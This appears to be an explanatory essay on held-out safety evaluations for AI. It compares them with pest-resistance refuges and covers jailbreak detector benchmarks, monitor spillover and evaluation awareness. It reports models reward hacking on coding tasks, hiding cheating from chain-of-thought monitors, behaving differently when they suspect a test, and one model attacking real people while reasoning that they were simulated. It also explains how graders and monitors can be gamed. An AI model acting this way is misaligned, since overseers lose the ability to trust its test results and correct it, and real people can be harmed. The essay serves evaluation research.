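In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a classifier's score can depend on how prompts are split between training and testing. He trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. He scored them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For one model, the AUC was 0.997 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but 0.912 when he left out one whole collection at a time and tested on it. The share of malicious-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 3 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000. Across four models, leaving out whole collections lowered the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points compared with ordinary cross-validation.

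Part of the trouble was that most collections were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A classifier could therefore label most prompts correctly by recognising their source, and one that Fomin trained to identify the source was right 96.6 percent of the time. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, did not close the gap. However, leaving out a collection isn't quite the same as leaving out a family of attacks, because a new collection may contain old attacks in an unfamiliar format.

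Studies that left out named attack families have found anything from near-total failure to near-perfect detection. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested detectors of network intrusions, not of attacks on language models, leaving out each of six families in turn. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best kind of detector caught an average of 76.2 percent of the unseen attacks and the worst caught 22.8 percent. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports 99.98 percent detection of left-out families, with no false alarms.

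The most likely explanation is that some left-out families closely resemble the ones in training. All four families in the prompt-leakage study aim to extract a developer's standing instructions. The only intrusion family that every detector caught also resembled one still in the training data. A high score on a left-out family is therefore stronger evidence when that family has little in common with the rest.

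One trial per family isn't enough either. An intrusion detector caught 88.2 percent of an unseen family in one training run and none of it in four others that differed only in their random starting point, so its average of about 18 percent doesn't match the result of any run.

Averages across families can mislead in the same way. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors on 12 families. Some detectors had a high AUC for a family but missed most of its attacks when the threshold was set to keep false alarms rare. Changing a detector's reference examples to improve its coverage of one family could reduce its coverage of others, so a better average might hide a new weakness.

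Harmless prompts also need to be realistic. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5 percent of a curated set of harmless prompts. For one model, the detector then flagged 23.6 percent of harmless prompts from real users.

Some researchers now limit their claims to what their data split can support. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) treats scores on ordinary random splits as a ceiling and scores on reserved attack families as the relevant measure for deployment. It also reserves harmless sessions from the same computers as the reserved attacks, so that a detector can't succeed by recognising the computer. *NeuroTrace* (2026) avoids calling a detector "attack-agnostic" when it was trained on every attack family in its test.

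Without such labels, an impressive result can be hard to interpret. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the plain request. They chose between versions of the model on one pair of benchmarks and reported results on others, which is good practice. On one of those others, the share of successful attacks fell from 67.8 to 2.9 percent, but the benchmark mixed jailbreaks from training with new ones. If only new jailbreaks succeeded, their success rate would be 5.8 percent if they made up half the benchmark and 29 percent if they made up a tenth.

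### Later attacks and adaptive attacks

It helps to test a defence on attacks that appeared after it was finished, because its designers could not have chosen them. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) compiled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

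This is a more realistic test than removing a family from an old dataset, because the later prompts contained whatever mixture of old and new tricks people were using. It may still overestimate how well the detector would perform against attackers who try to evade it. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or try to get around it, and the people who wrote these prompts were trying to get past chatbots. The dataset also includes only jailbreaks that people shared or posted and that work with many different requests.

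Defences that looked strong on static attack sets have often failed against adaptive attacks, including twelve recent ones that Fomin mentions.

Good results at several of these levels are more convincing than one good result. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, randomly assigned half of their 808 harmful requests to fitting a defence and half to testing it. They used five types of attack for fitting, left out seven, and scored an adaptive attack separately. For all four models they tested, the defence balanced safety and usefulness better than its closest rival on both the unseen types and the adaptive attack. This is good evidence that it is the better of the two defences, but weaker evidence about how often it would fail in use, since a more skilful or patient attacker might do better than the one adaptive method they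 tried.

### Recording which tests have guided decisions

A test can be new to the model and still have influenced the people building it. Oblakov and colleagues kept four sets out of training, but they disclose that three of them had guided decisions about which changes to accept. They hadn't counted how often they consulted those three, so nobody can calculate how far the scores might have drifted. They reserved the fourth before development began and scored it once, after the filter was final:

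| Error | Two development sets | Reserved set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 11.4% and 20.6% | 9.0% |
| Safe replies wrongly flagged | 4.3% and 19.3% | 56.3% |

The filter was slightly better than before at catching harmful requests, but it flagged 40 of 71 safe replies. Adaptive reuse probably doesn't explain all of the increase in false flags. The safe replies in the reserved set came from conversations that included an attempted attack, and many had an unusual style. Oblakov and colleagues therefore treat the result as a stress test rather than a measure of how much their earlier decisions had inflated the scores. It still revealed a serious weakness that the development sets had mostly missed.

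The record should also cover any overlap between the test and the training data. The same filter caught 99.9 percent of attacks in a Russian test, but at least 27.1 percent of that test overlapped the filter's training data. *GuardNet* (2026) also discloses that its near-perfect results come from a setting with partial leakage, and reports an AUC of 0.747 on a blind set of 200 prompts.

Good records are harder to keep when a project goes through several rounds. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, built a layer of safety instructions and filters around a chat model and had a second model repeatedly revise that layer. They used one set of items to suggest revisions, another to decide which to keep, and a third for testing. After reading the test failures, the team rewrote the safety layer, so they counted those test items as used and drew new ones. The new items had the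 same jailbreak templates, and the team describes them as "fresh in content but not in framing".

For the next round they set aside 290 items that no earlier step had used. With a version they had already rejected, one of the two models then gave no unsafe replies, a better result than with the version they had kept. They still rejected it, because one run was not enough evidence to justify the change and confirming the result would require another unseen set. They later adjusted a text-cleaning step after seeing how it handled two more kinds of altered text, and they state that those results are not held out.

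For each batch of items, a useful record would list which attack families and templates had already appeared in development, who had seen the scores, and what they changed afterwards, since most of this is impossible to reconstruct later.

### Keeping a reserve current

A reserve of attacks becomes less useful as developers learn from it and as attackers switch to new methods. Replacing the reserved attacks helps with both problems but makes scores from different years harder to compare.

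Dated batches follow what people actually send, but a higher failure rate may come from a weaker defence or from harder attacks. Developers can tell which by running an unchanged system on every batch, as Piet and colleagues did. Their first detector stayed the same for nine months, so the rise in missed jailbreaks must have come from the prompts. The method needs a continuing source of prompts, and one of the websites they relied on is no longer active.

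Testers can also write new versions of attacks whose general mechanism is known. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) do this in *AI Security Leaderboard* at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation that tests other companies' models. They adapt published methods instead of copying them because companies tend to fix the exact prompts that circulate widely. Using the same attack families in each batch helps comparison, but the new versions may accidentally be easier or harder than the old ones, as may have happened with the new ImageNet photographs.

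FAR.AI plans to expand its standard in numbered versions, so passing version 1.0 won't mean the same as passing a later one. Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, and Timm and colleagues say that meeting it doesn't guarantee security.

The simplest way to keep scores comparable is to collect a large pool at the start, test on a random part of it, and then move the used items to the practice set. Successive batches then differ only by chance, but two batches of 225 attacks could still show failure rates 4 percentage points apart if the true rate were 5 percent both times. Pools also run out. When Khan and colleagues put together their 290 items, one benchmark had only eight unused goals left, so they had to repeat each one in five framings. A pool also contains only the attacks known when it was collected.

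Piet and colleagues combined retirement with dated batches. Each week, their second detector labelled the new prompts and then trained on its own labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 percent to 0.3 percent. This method relies on attacks changing gradually, because a detector that labels a completely new attack as harmless will then learn that mistake.

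Independent red teams are the best protection against the blind spots of the people who wrote the first test, but their results are the hardest to compare. If last year's team found ten failures and this year's team finds two, the system may have improved, or the new team may have had less time, skill or access. Evaluators could also give each team an older system with known failures, much as laboratories test susceptible insects alongside wild ones. If a team misses most of the known failures, finding few in the new system is weak evidence that the system has improved. Once developers receive a team's successful attacks so they can fix the failures, those attacks belong in the practice set.

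A change in scoring can make test results misleading to compare, even when the attacks stay much the same. Khan and colleagues tested whether models would obey instructions hidden in a document. In their first two rounds, an AI judge scored GPT-5.3-Codex without the safety layer as obeying in 24 and 18 percent of cases. On the 290 new items, with a corrected judge, the figure was zero. The old judge had often counted replies as obeying the hidden instruction when they merely described it. Someone comparing the rounds might have concluded that the model had become immune. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping old replies and rescoring them whenever the judge changes.

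### Why an average is not a limit

Even a well-kept reserve measures the average success rate of its attacks. If attack i makes up a share wᵢ of the reserve and succeeds with probability fᵢ, the model's failure rate on the reserve estimates the sum of wᵢfᵢ over those attacks. An attacker who can choose will look for the attack with the largest fᵢ, which may not be in the reserve.

Suppose a company reserves 1,000 different attacks, and only one of them works, but it works every time. The measured failure rate is 0.1 percent. An attacker who tried the same 1,000 in random order would need about 500 attempts on average to find the one that works, and would then succeed every time. If the attacker shared it, others could use it without searching.

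Even if none of the 1,000 attacks worked, the rule of three would limit the failure rate only for attacks drawn the same way as the reserve. It puts no upper limit on the failure rate against an attacker who adapts by studying the system's replies, because that attacker chooses attacks differently.

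## Alignment tests kept out of training

The attacks in a reserve all come from people trying to make a system misbehave, whereas an alignment test looks for misbehaviour that no user requested, such as cheating on a task or hiding a mistake. Developers can keep such a test out of training, but they still train the model in other ways, often against a monitor meant to discourage the same misbehaviour. The reserved test may then become less accurate even though nobody has trained on it. This spillover is the counterpart of cross-resistance between toxins.

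### Training against one monitor and checking the others

In 2026 researchers at Aether Research, an AI safety group, tried to measure spillover. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on programming exercises where it could cheat. A program rewarded any code that passed a simple public test, so the model could write the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem. In runs where the model did not cheat, its score levelled off at about 60 percent, so it could score higher by cheating.

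The researchers also penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged its work as suspicious. Each of these runs used one monitor for the penalty, while the others scored the same work without affecting training. Control runs had no penalty.

Two of the monitors were language models. On a set of examples, the stronger one, DeepSeek's chat model, had an AUROC of 0.99, and the weaker one, Claude Haiku 3, had 0.90. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in Fomin's study. Here it is the chance that a monitor rates a cheating solution as more suspicious than an honest one. Each language model had two versions, one given only Qwen's final output and one also given the reasoning Qwen wrote beforehand.

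The other two monitors were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The researchers fed the trained model's text to an unchanged copy of the original model and applied the probes to that copy, so a probe's accuracy could fall only if the text had changed.

A monitor can get worse in two ways. Its scores for cheating may drop below the threshold for raising an alarm, which developers can sometimes fix by lowering the threshold. Or its scores for cheating and honest work may overlap more, so that no threshold separates them well. The researchers measured this separation with d′:

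d′ = (average score for cheating − average score for honest work) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation describes how widely the scores spread around their average. At a d′ of 0, the monitor is no better than guessing.

In one run, the researchers trained the model against the weaker language model. The stronger language model had no influence on that training, yet the d′ of its version that read the reasoning fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. Given 1,000 pairs of one cheating and one honest solution, that version would now rank about 190 pairs in the wrong order instead of 4.

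The practical loss could be larger than it looks from the AUROC. If the scores for honest and cheating solutions follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest solutions would catch about 92 percent of the cheating at the original d′ and only 14 percent at the new one. The weaker monitor and both probes did even worse, with a d′ of about 0.

The stronger monitor still gave cheating high suspicion scores, but its scores for honest work had risen too. Developers who kept the old threshold would therefore see more false alarms, which would at least show them that something was wrong.

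That run was a case study, and the average results were more mixed:

| Monitor used for the penalty | Average change in the held-out monitors |
|---|---|
| None | Most became slightly worse |
| Weaker language model | The probes became worse |
| Stronger language model | Most became better |
| A probe | The language-model monitors became much worse |

The last three rows allow for the slight decline in the control runs. The averages include only runs in which the model cheated more than 10 percent of the time at some point.

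Training against one monitor doesn't always make the others less effective. The strong monitor was very hard to get past, and training against it usually left the remaining monitors better at recognising cheating. In the rare cases where the model lowered the strong monitor's suspicion score, the weaker monitor's score fell at least as much. Those cases are a poor basis for prediction, because the strong monitor's score had often fallen only from 1.0 to 0.9.

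The experiment used one model and one kind of task, with a few dozen runs and wide margins of error. The researchers could not have predicted beforehand whether training against a probe would help or harm the language-model monitors. They recommend that anyone who relies on a held-out monitor have some evidence, or at least a theory, that it will still work after the training, which is a stricter requirement than keeping the monitor out of training.

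This also differs from requiring monitors to make different mistakes. Two monitors might miss different kinds of cheating today and still lose accuracy together as training continues. MacDermott's retries rely on a test staying as accurate on the hundredth model as on the first, but spillover could reduce its accuracy if developers train each model against a related monitor.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

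Training on something close to a test can also raise the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt to make a model better behaved by training it on suitable stories. Language models learn from web text that includes many stories of AI turning against people, and some researchers suspect that this teaches models to act the same way. Tice and colleagues had found that training on documents about misbehaving AI made models behave worse, and that documents about well-behaved AI might help.

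OpenAI tested this on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents, including news articles and film plots, in which an AI chose the right action. Another trained on the same number of documents in which the AI chose the wrong action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning. OpenAI left out its usual safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

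The results depended on how closely the evaluation resembled the stories:

| Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions used to create the documents | Good stories best, bad stories worst |
| Multiple-choice questions drawn from an AI safety textbook | A smaller difference |
| Seven chat evaluations | No consistent difference between good and bad stories |
| Tasks where the model acts as an agent | No significant difference on average |

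The model trained on the bad stories did better on a chat evaluation of concern for people's long-term well-being. The good stories helped on a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail. On all seven chat evaluations, models trained on either kind of story behaved at least as well as the model trained on none. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may have made alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the stories ended.

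A developer who used only the multiple-choice questions would have wrongly concluded that the good stories worked. Keeping those questions secret wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the questions and the stories covered much the same situations. The more realistic evaluations were more useful because they resembled the training material less.

This is an early negative result for one set of stories, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. OpenAI also didn't check whether the stories made the model better at recognising tests. If they did, even a real improvement in scores could have come from the model recognising the test.

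### Whether to train on alignment signals

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wants developers to keep at least one test that they never train on, and to avoid training on anything remotely similar to it. Otherwise they can't make a good case that the model hasn't learned to fool the test. He thinks the best candidate is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, though he would prefer several such tests.

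The post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for using more alignment signals in training. It acknowledges that a signal is much more useful for evaluation if developers haven't trained on it. But a model that has never trained on anything like a high-stakes situation might behave badly in one. The post therefore suggests training on some signals, perhaps many, and reserving others for evaluation. The reserved signals may then be less independent of the training, but this may be worth accepting if it lets developers remove much more bad behaviour.

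The argument depends on strong and varied training signals. A model might get past a single monitor by misbehaving in a way the monitor can't detect. If several good monitors check for different signs of misbehavior, behaving well may be easier to learn than getting past all of them.

Some experiments support this. In one that the post cites, FAR.AI used lie detectors to help decide which answers a model should learn to prefer. The models ended up lying more than 85 percent of the time when the detectors caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, and less than 25 percent of the time when the detectors caught more than about 80 percent. Anthropic trained a model to put hidden flaws in code and found that reasoning helped it evade either of two monitors alone, but not both together.

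However, when OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought, the model kept cheating but its chain of thought stopped revealing it. A commenter, Josh Levy, objected that this monitor had access only to the model's reasoning, while a monitor in real use could also have access to its actions. Using a monitor with access to both might have made honest work easier than cheating.

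FAR.AI could measure how often its models lied because its data paired truthful answers with deceptive ones. Developers preparing a release don't have an answer key for everything the model might do. One critic of the post made the related objection that developers need a held-out test to know whether training has produced good behaviour or better-hidden misbehaviour. The critic also thought the post put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because companies tend to treat a training method as safe until someone shows that it hides problems.

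The post's author replied that people can also judge a training method by thinking through what it rewards. Parents don't usually hold back lessons about how to behave in some situations just so they can test their children on them later. The comparison is imperfect, as the author admitted, because parents can keep watching for years and most children can't do much damage in the meantime.

The disagreement is partly about degree. Neel Nanda, who studies how models work internally, expects developers who train against a fixed probe could still build a new one afterwards to check the result. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps, because the model might then learn to organise its internals in ways that no probe can easily read. Aether found that training against a probe also did a lot of damage to monitors that never looked at internal activations, which suggests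 checking those monitors too.

The chain of thought may also be a less dependable reserve than Kokotajlo hopes. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the company's report on its tests of the new model), the model sometimes speculated in its written reasoning about satisfying the program grading its work in ways that departed from the task. This happened in about 0.1 percent of training episodes. The model's internal activations showed signs of adapting to the grader in about 0.5 percent of the episodes that Anthropic sampled. The gap shows that the written reasoning leaves things out, but it doesn't measure hidden cheating, because Anthropic considered some of those cases harmless.

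Newer models may leave out more. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release.

### Testing many snapshots of a model

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, at many points during training. If they run a test on each snapshot and adjust the training based on the scores, the test can become less reliable, even if they never train on it. Picking the snapshot with the best score also favors lucky results, as picking the best of many private variants can on Chatbot Arena.

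One critic raised this problem with Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4. In the critic's reading, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots, used the results to guide training, and would stop once the results were good enough. Any model this process produced would pass, even if it behaved well only in the tested situations or only when it recognised a test.

A co-author of Anthropic's assessment, speaking personally, said that this wasn't a good description of how the company had worked. Most of the assessment came from automated and human searches for inputs that made the model misbehave, with no fixed list of questions to pass. Anthropic made little or no attempt to fix some problems. For example, it didn't understand why the model sometimes chose blackmail in a test scenario, and it rejected training on similar scenarios as too narrow a fix.

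The co-author agreed that the criticism applied to some ordinary behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Adaptive searches only postpone the problem, because developers could keep making changes until their best searches found nothing. The co-author didn't think Anthropic had done much of this, and added that the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. The main argument for releasing the model was that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

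The critic wanted developers to reserve some evaluations for the final snapshot and use them only to decide on release, but acknowledged that this is hard to sustain. If the final snapshot fails, the developers will presumably try to fix it, and the reserved evaluations will then have guided development. Developers can still limit this influence by using those evaluations much less often than their everyday tests.

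Testing only the final snapshot of a model may come too late to prevent harm. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related problems, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that companies often use models internally long before releasing them. A dangerous model could do serious harm in that time.

Aether's monitors also tended to lose accuracy gradually, so a few checks during training might reveal a decline that a single final check would miss. But developers who change the training after each check would again be tuning the model to the held-out monitors. A sensible compromise is to test every important snapshot with one set of evaluations and save a second set for the release decision.

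### Tests that a model recognises

Keeping a test secret prevents a model from learning the questions beforehand, but the model may still notice during the test that the situation looks artificial. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is called evaluation awareness. Monitoring insects for resistance doesn't have this problem, because a resistant caterpillar won't recognise a laboratory test and hide its resistance.

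Suppose evaluators ask an AI agent to manage a furniture shop's accounts and leave it an easy opportunity to steal. The shop has only three customers, all its invoices carry the same date, and the password to the bank account is in a file called "passwords". A capable model could easily suspect a test, even though nobody has published the scenario and nothing like it appears in the training data. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) similarly warns that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test.

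Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe awareness of being tested in several of its models. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no extreme misbehaviour in an early version, but also reported that the model often said it might be in a test (system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*). According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

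A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model was privately considering that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted only transcripts in which evaluation awareness appeared to influence a particular choice. The share was 43 percent, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). In cheema's view, the system card gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

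Using a different measure, AISI found an even higher rate. In its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and even a model that believes it may not behave differently. If the model wondered about tests just as often in ordinary use, it might behave the same way in both settings. The danger comes from a difference between the two settings, which the 96 percent figure doesn't measure.

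The possible effect on a test is still large. A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks, but never when it suspects a test, would misbehave in only 0.04 percent of test cases if it suspected a test in 96 percent of them. By the rule of three, evaluators would normally need about 300 clean trials to rule out a 1 percent failure rate. With this model they would need about 7,500, but they wouldn't know to run that many.

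Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on Opus 4.8. Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness, and the model's willingness to help with misuse and its unprompted deception both increased moderately. But suppressing one meaningless pattern, as a control, reduced the model's remarks about being tested by roughly as much. Some of the change in behaviour might therefore have come from disturbing the model's internals rather than from removing its awareness.

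The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of better training or greater awareness of tests. A reserved test can't separate these explanations if the newer models recognise it more easily.

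A model can also be wrong about what is a test. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

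Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think nothing is real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only because it suspects a test.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that simulates the conditions in which people use a model. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals as well, so they can look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention this.

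Testers can also measure whether a model can tell a test from real use by showing it records of both and asking which is which. In AISI's trial, Opus 4.8 answered correctly 79 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Opus 4.7. If half the records came from tests, guessing would score 50 percent, so a more realistic test should bring a model's score closer to 50 percent.

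## Rules, compliance and custody of the tests

Keeping a refuge or a reserved test requires people to give up something now for a later benefit that goes partly to others. Whether they do so depends on rules, inspections and incentives.

### One farm's cost and its neighbours' benefit

Suppose 100 equal farms share one moth population, and each plants a 20 percent refuge. If one farmer plants only Bt corn, the region's refuge shrinks from 20 to 19.8 percent. In the one-gene model with fully recessive resistance, resistance becomes common after about 255 generations instead of 258. That farmer avoids the pest damage on the former refuge but bears only about a hundredth of the harm from earlier resistance. If all 100 farmers reason the same way, the refuge disappears.

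Real farmers are less selfish than this. Carrière and colleagues cite research showing that many people will preserve a shared resource as long as their peers do too. They also report that growers follow the rules much more closely after a crisis in which no pesticide works, but by then a new refuge can do little.

### What US growers must plant

EPA sets the size of a separate corn refuge by pest, region and number of toxins:

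| Bt corn | Corn Belt | Cotton regions |
|---|---|---|
| One toxin against moths | 20% | 50% |
| Pyramid against moths | 5% | 20% |
| One toxin against rootworm | 20% | 20% |
| Pyramid against rootworm | 5% | 5% |

Cotton growers in the Southeast don't have to plant a refuge, because weeds and other crops there produce enough susceptible moths. Growers in the western states covered by the pink bollworm eradication programme don't need one either. Elsewhere, a refuge must cover 5 percent of the cotton area if it is unsprayed and 20 percent if it is sprayed, because spraying kills some of the susceptible moths.

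EPA leaves most of the enforcement to the companies that sell the seed. They have to teach growers the rules, run an anonymous online survey and visit farms. A grower who breaks the rules gets a warning letter, more training and another visit the next season. One who breaks them two years in a row can lose access to that company's Bt seed for the following season. Carrière and colleagues describe the limit as two violations within five years, and they point out that the grower can still buy Bt seed from another company. A company that enforces the rule may therefore lose a customer to a competitor.

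### How many growers comply

Bt seed companies also produce most of the compliance data. Each year, a consortium of them sends EPA a report based on grower surveys and farm visits.

The consortium began telephone surveys in 2000. Over the first few years, the share of growers meeting the 20 percent size rule rose from 87 to 91 percent, and the share whose refuge was close enough rose from 82 to 96 percent. A refuge has to meet both requirements, so the share of growers in full compliance could have been lower than either figure. The telephone surveys also left out farms with less than 200 acres of corn. Farm visits in 2004 found 95.4 percent compliance, but a separate survey in Minnesota and Wisconsin, using a more comprehensive measure, put compliance at 60 to 75 percent.

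Better Farming's *Corn pest group urges refuge compliance* reports that, in a Canadian government audit, the share of growers with a large enough refuge fell from 94 percent in 2005 to 82 percent in 2008, while the share who planted any refuge rose from 91 to 93 percent. The 94 percent can't refer to all growers, since only 91 percent had a refuge. If the 94 and 82 percent figures refer to growers who had planted one, the share of all growers with a large enough refuge fell from about 86 to 76 percent.

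*Complacency on the Farm*, by the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, used the companies' own reports to examine compliance in the United States. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, the group wanted EPA to make companies inspect fields regularly and to restrict seed sales in areas where many growers broke the rules. It also wanted growers to hand over purchase records and maps of their fields.

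### Refuge seed in the bag

Seed blends include the refuge in the bag, so growers who plant them can't skip it. The first blend sold contained 90 percent Bt seed and 10 percent ordinary seed. EPA now allows blends with 5 percent ordinary seed for pyramids, although growers in cotton regions must also plant a separate refuge. Seed World reports that the share of surveyed growers who planted only blends rose from 18 percent in 2013 to 47 percent in 2014.

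In the one-gene model, the gain from guaranteeing compliance with a seed blend is small compared with the possible loss from larval movement. Suppose 70 percent of growers plant a 5 percent refuge and the rest plant none, so the refuge covers 3.5 percent of the land. If h = 0, resistance becomes common after 42 generations, compared with 59 if a blend guarantees the full 5 percent. But if larvae crawling between the mixed plants raise h to just 0.05, resistance becomes common in the blend after only 8 generations.

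EPA's scientific advisers recommended not selling seed blends in the South, where pest pressure is higher, according to DTN/Progressive Farmer's *How to Save Bt* (2020).

### The 2021 framework and a newer proposal

EPA consulted those advisers in 2018 and published draft rules in 2020. The draft would have phased out some pyramids, raised the refuge share in Corn Belt blends from 5 to 10 percent, and sooner cut off growers and seed dealers who broke the rules. It would still have allowed blends in the South, as long as growers also planted a 20 percent block of ordinary corn.

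The National Corn Growers Association objected that removing some pyramids would make growers rely on the few that remained, which could speed up resistance to them. NCGA (2020) also complained that EPA had given no data on how a 10 percent blend would affect resistance. Agri-Pulse's *Objections raised to EPA proposal to protect use of Bt traits* quotes the US Department of Agriculture's view that the list of products to phase down was "too indiscriminate". The department added that the corn earworm doesn't survive the winter in the Corn Belt and is seldom a serious pest there.

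The revised framework followed in December 2021. EPA (2021) lists changes to monitoring, annual reporting, the definition of resistance, the response to resistant pests and the phasing down of products. The agency planned to amend each company's registrations to match and to finalise the framework in 2022. Its overview of the rules still links to the 2021 version and gives 5 percent as the refuge share for pyramid blends.

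More recently, EPA proposed making growers buy refuge seed whenever they buy Bt corn seed. Dominic Reisig and Katherine Dentzman consider this a step in the right direction but too focused on growers, according to an account of their paper in NC State University's *How social science helps keep bugs off corn* (2026). High-yielding corn without Bt is hard to find, and seed companies have little reason to promote it. A new variety also takes about five years to reach the market. Carrière and colleagues add that patents let companies charge extra for Bt seed, which encourages them to put their breeding effort into Bt varieties.

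India has already tried something close to the EPA proposal. Its rules require refuges, and approved Bt cotton seed came with refuge seed, but farmers seldom planted refuges. Many also bought unapproved Bt seed, which came without refuge seed. The US market is more tightly controlled, but growers there could also buy refuge seed and not plant it. Reisig and Dentzman suggest tracking seed through the supply chain to make sure dealers sell enough refuge seed, although that wouldn't show whether anyone planted it.

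### AILuminate's hidden prompts

Agricultural regulators have to get growers to plant enough refuge, whereas AI evaluators have to keep a test from being used too much. One of the largest shared safety tests is AILuminate, run by MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes companies and academics. The test's prompts to a chatbot cover 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and a group of AI models grades the replies. MLCommons reports having 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones for each language.

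According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the organisers collected more than twice as many prompts as one test needed and split them into the two sets. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) adds that the split was random. A random split makes memorisation easy to spot. If a chatbot gives harmful replies to about 1 percent of prompts, its rates on the two sets would rarely differ by more than about 0.25 percentage points by chance. A larger gap, with fewer harmful replies on the practice set, would suggest that developers had tuned the chatbot to that set.

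The random split can't reveal whether a chatbot has been tuned to features that both sets share. The same three suppliers wrote both sets, using the same two kinds of user: one who asks directly and one who adds a simple excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A chatbot that has learned to refuse requests with that excuse will do well on both sets.

Practice runs could also leak information about the grader, because developers can use an online practice test that has the same private grader as the official test. The practice test has 12,000 prompts, which MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes as about half of the full set. These are probably all practice prompts, since practice prompts make up half of the 24,000 and the official ones are confidential. If they were instead a random half of the full set, about 6,000 official prompts would already have passed through developers'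 systems.

Ghosh and colleagues keep the grader's details secret because a developer could otherwise use the grader as a filter and get a perfect score with a system that isn't perfectly safe. Repeated practice runs could give a developer part of the same advantage. Suppose the grader tends to pass harmful replies that begin with a warning. A developer who tries many small changes might discover this without seeing the grader, and the trick would then work on the hidden prompts too. MLCommons could reduce the risk by limiting the number of practice runs, reporting only clear improvements as the Ladder does, or reserving one grader for official tests.

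The official test also exposes the prompts. Agreements with developers authorise the testing, but the developer's servers receive every prompt because MLCommons tests each system through its usual interface. MLCommons therefore keeps unused prompts in reserve. Its *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) describes plans to retire prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish between systems, and to check that the replacements still cover every hazard.

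*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* covers 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, including bias, poor coverage and becoming less useful over time. Keeping prompts secret does not prevent most of these. The review gave 26 benchmarks a median score of 5 out of 100 for how well they would last, while AILuminate scored 75. AILuminate's designers had worked through a similar list of possible failures beforehand, which probably helped.

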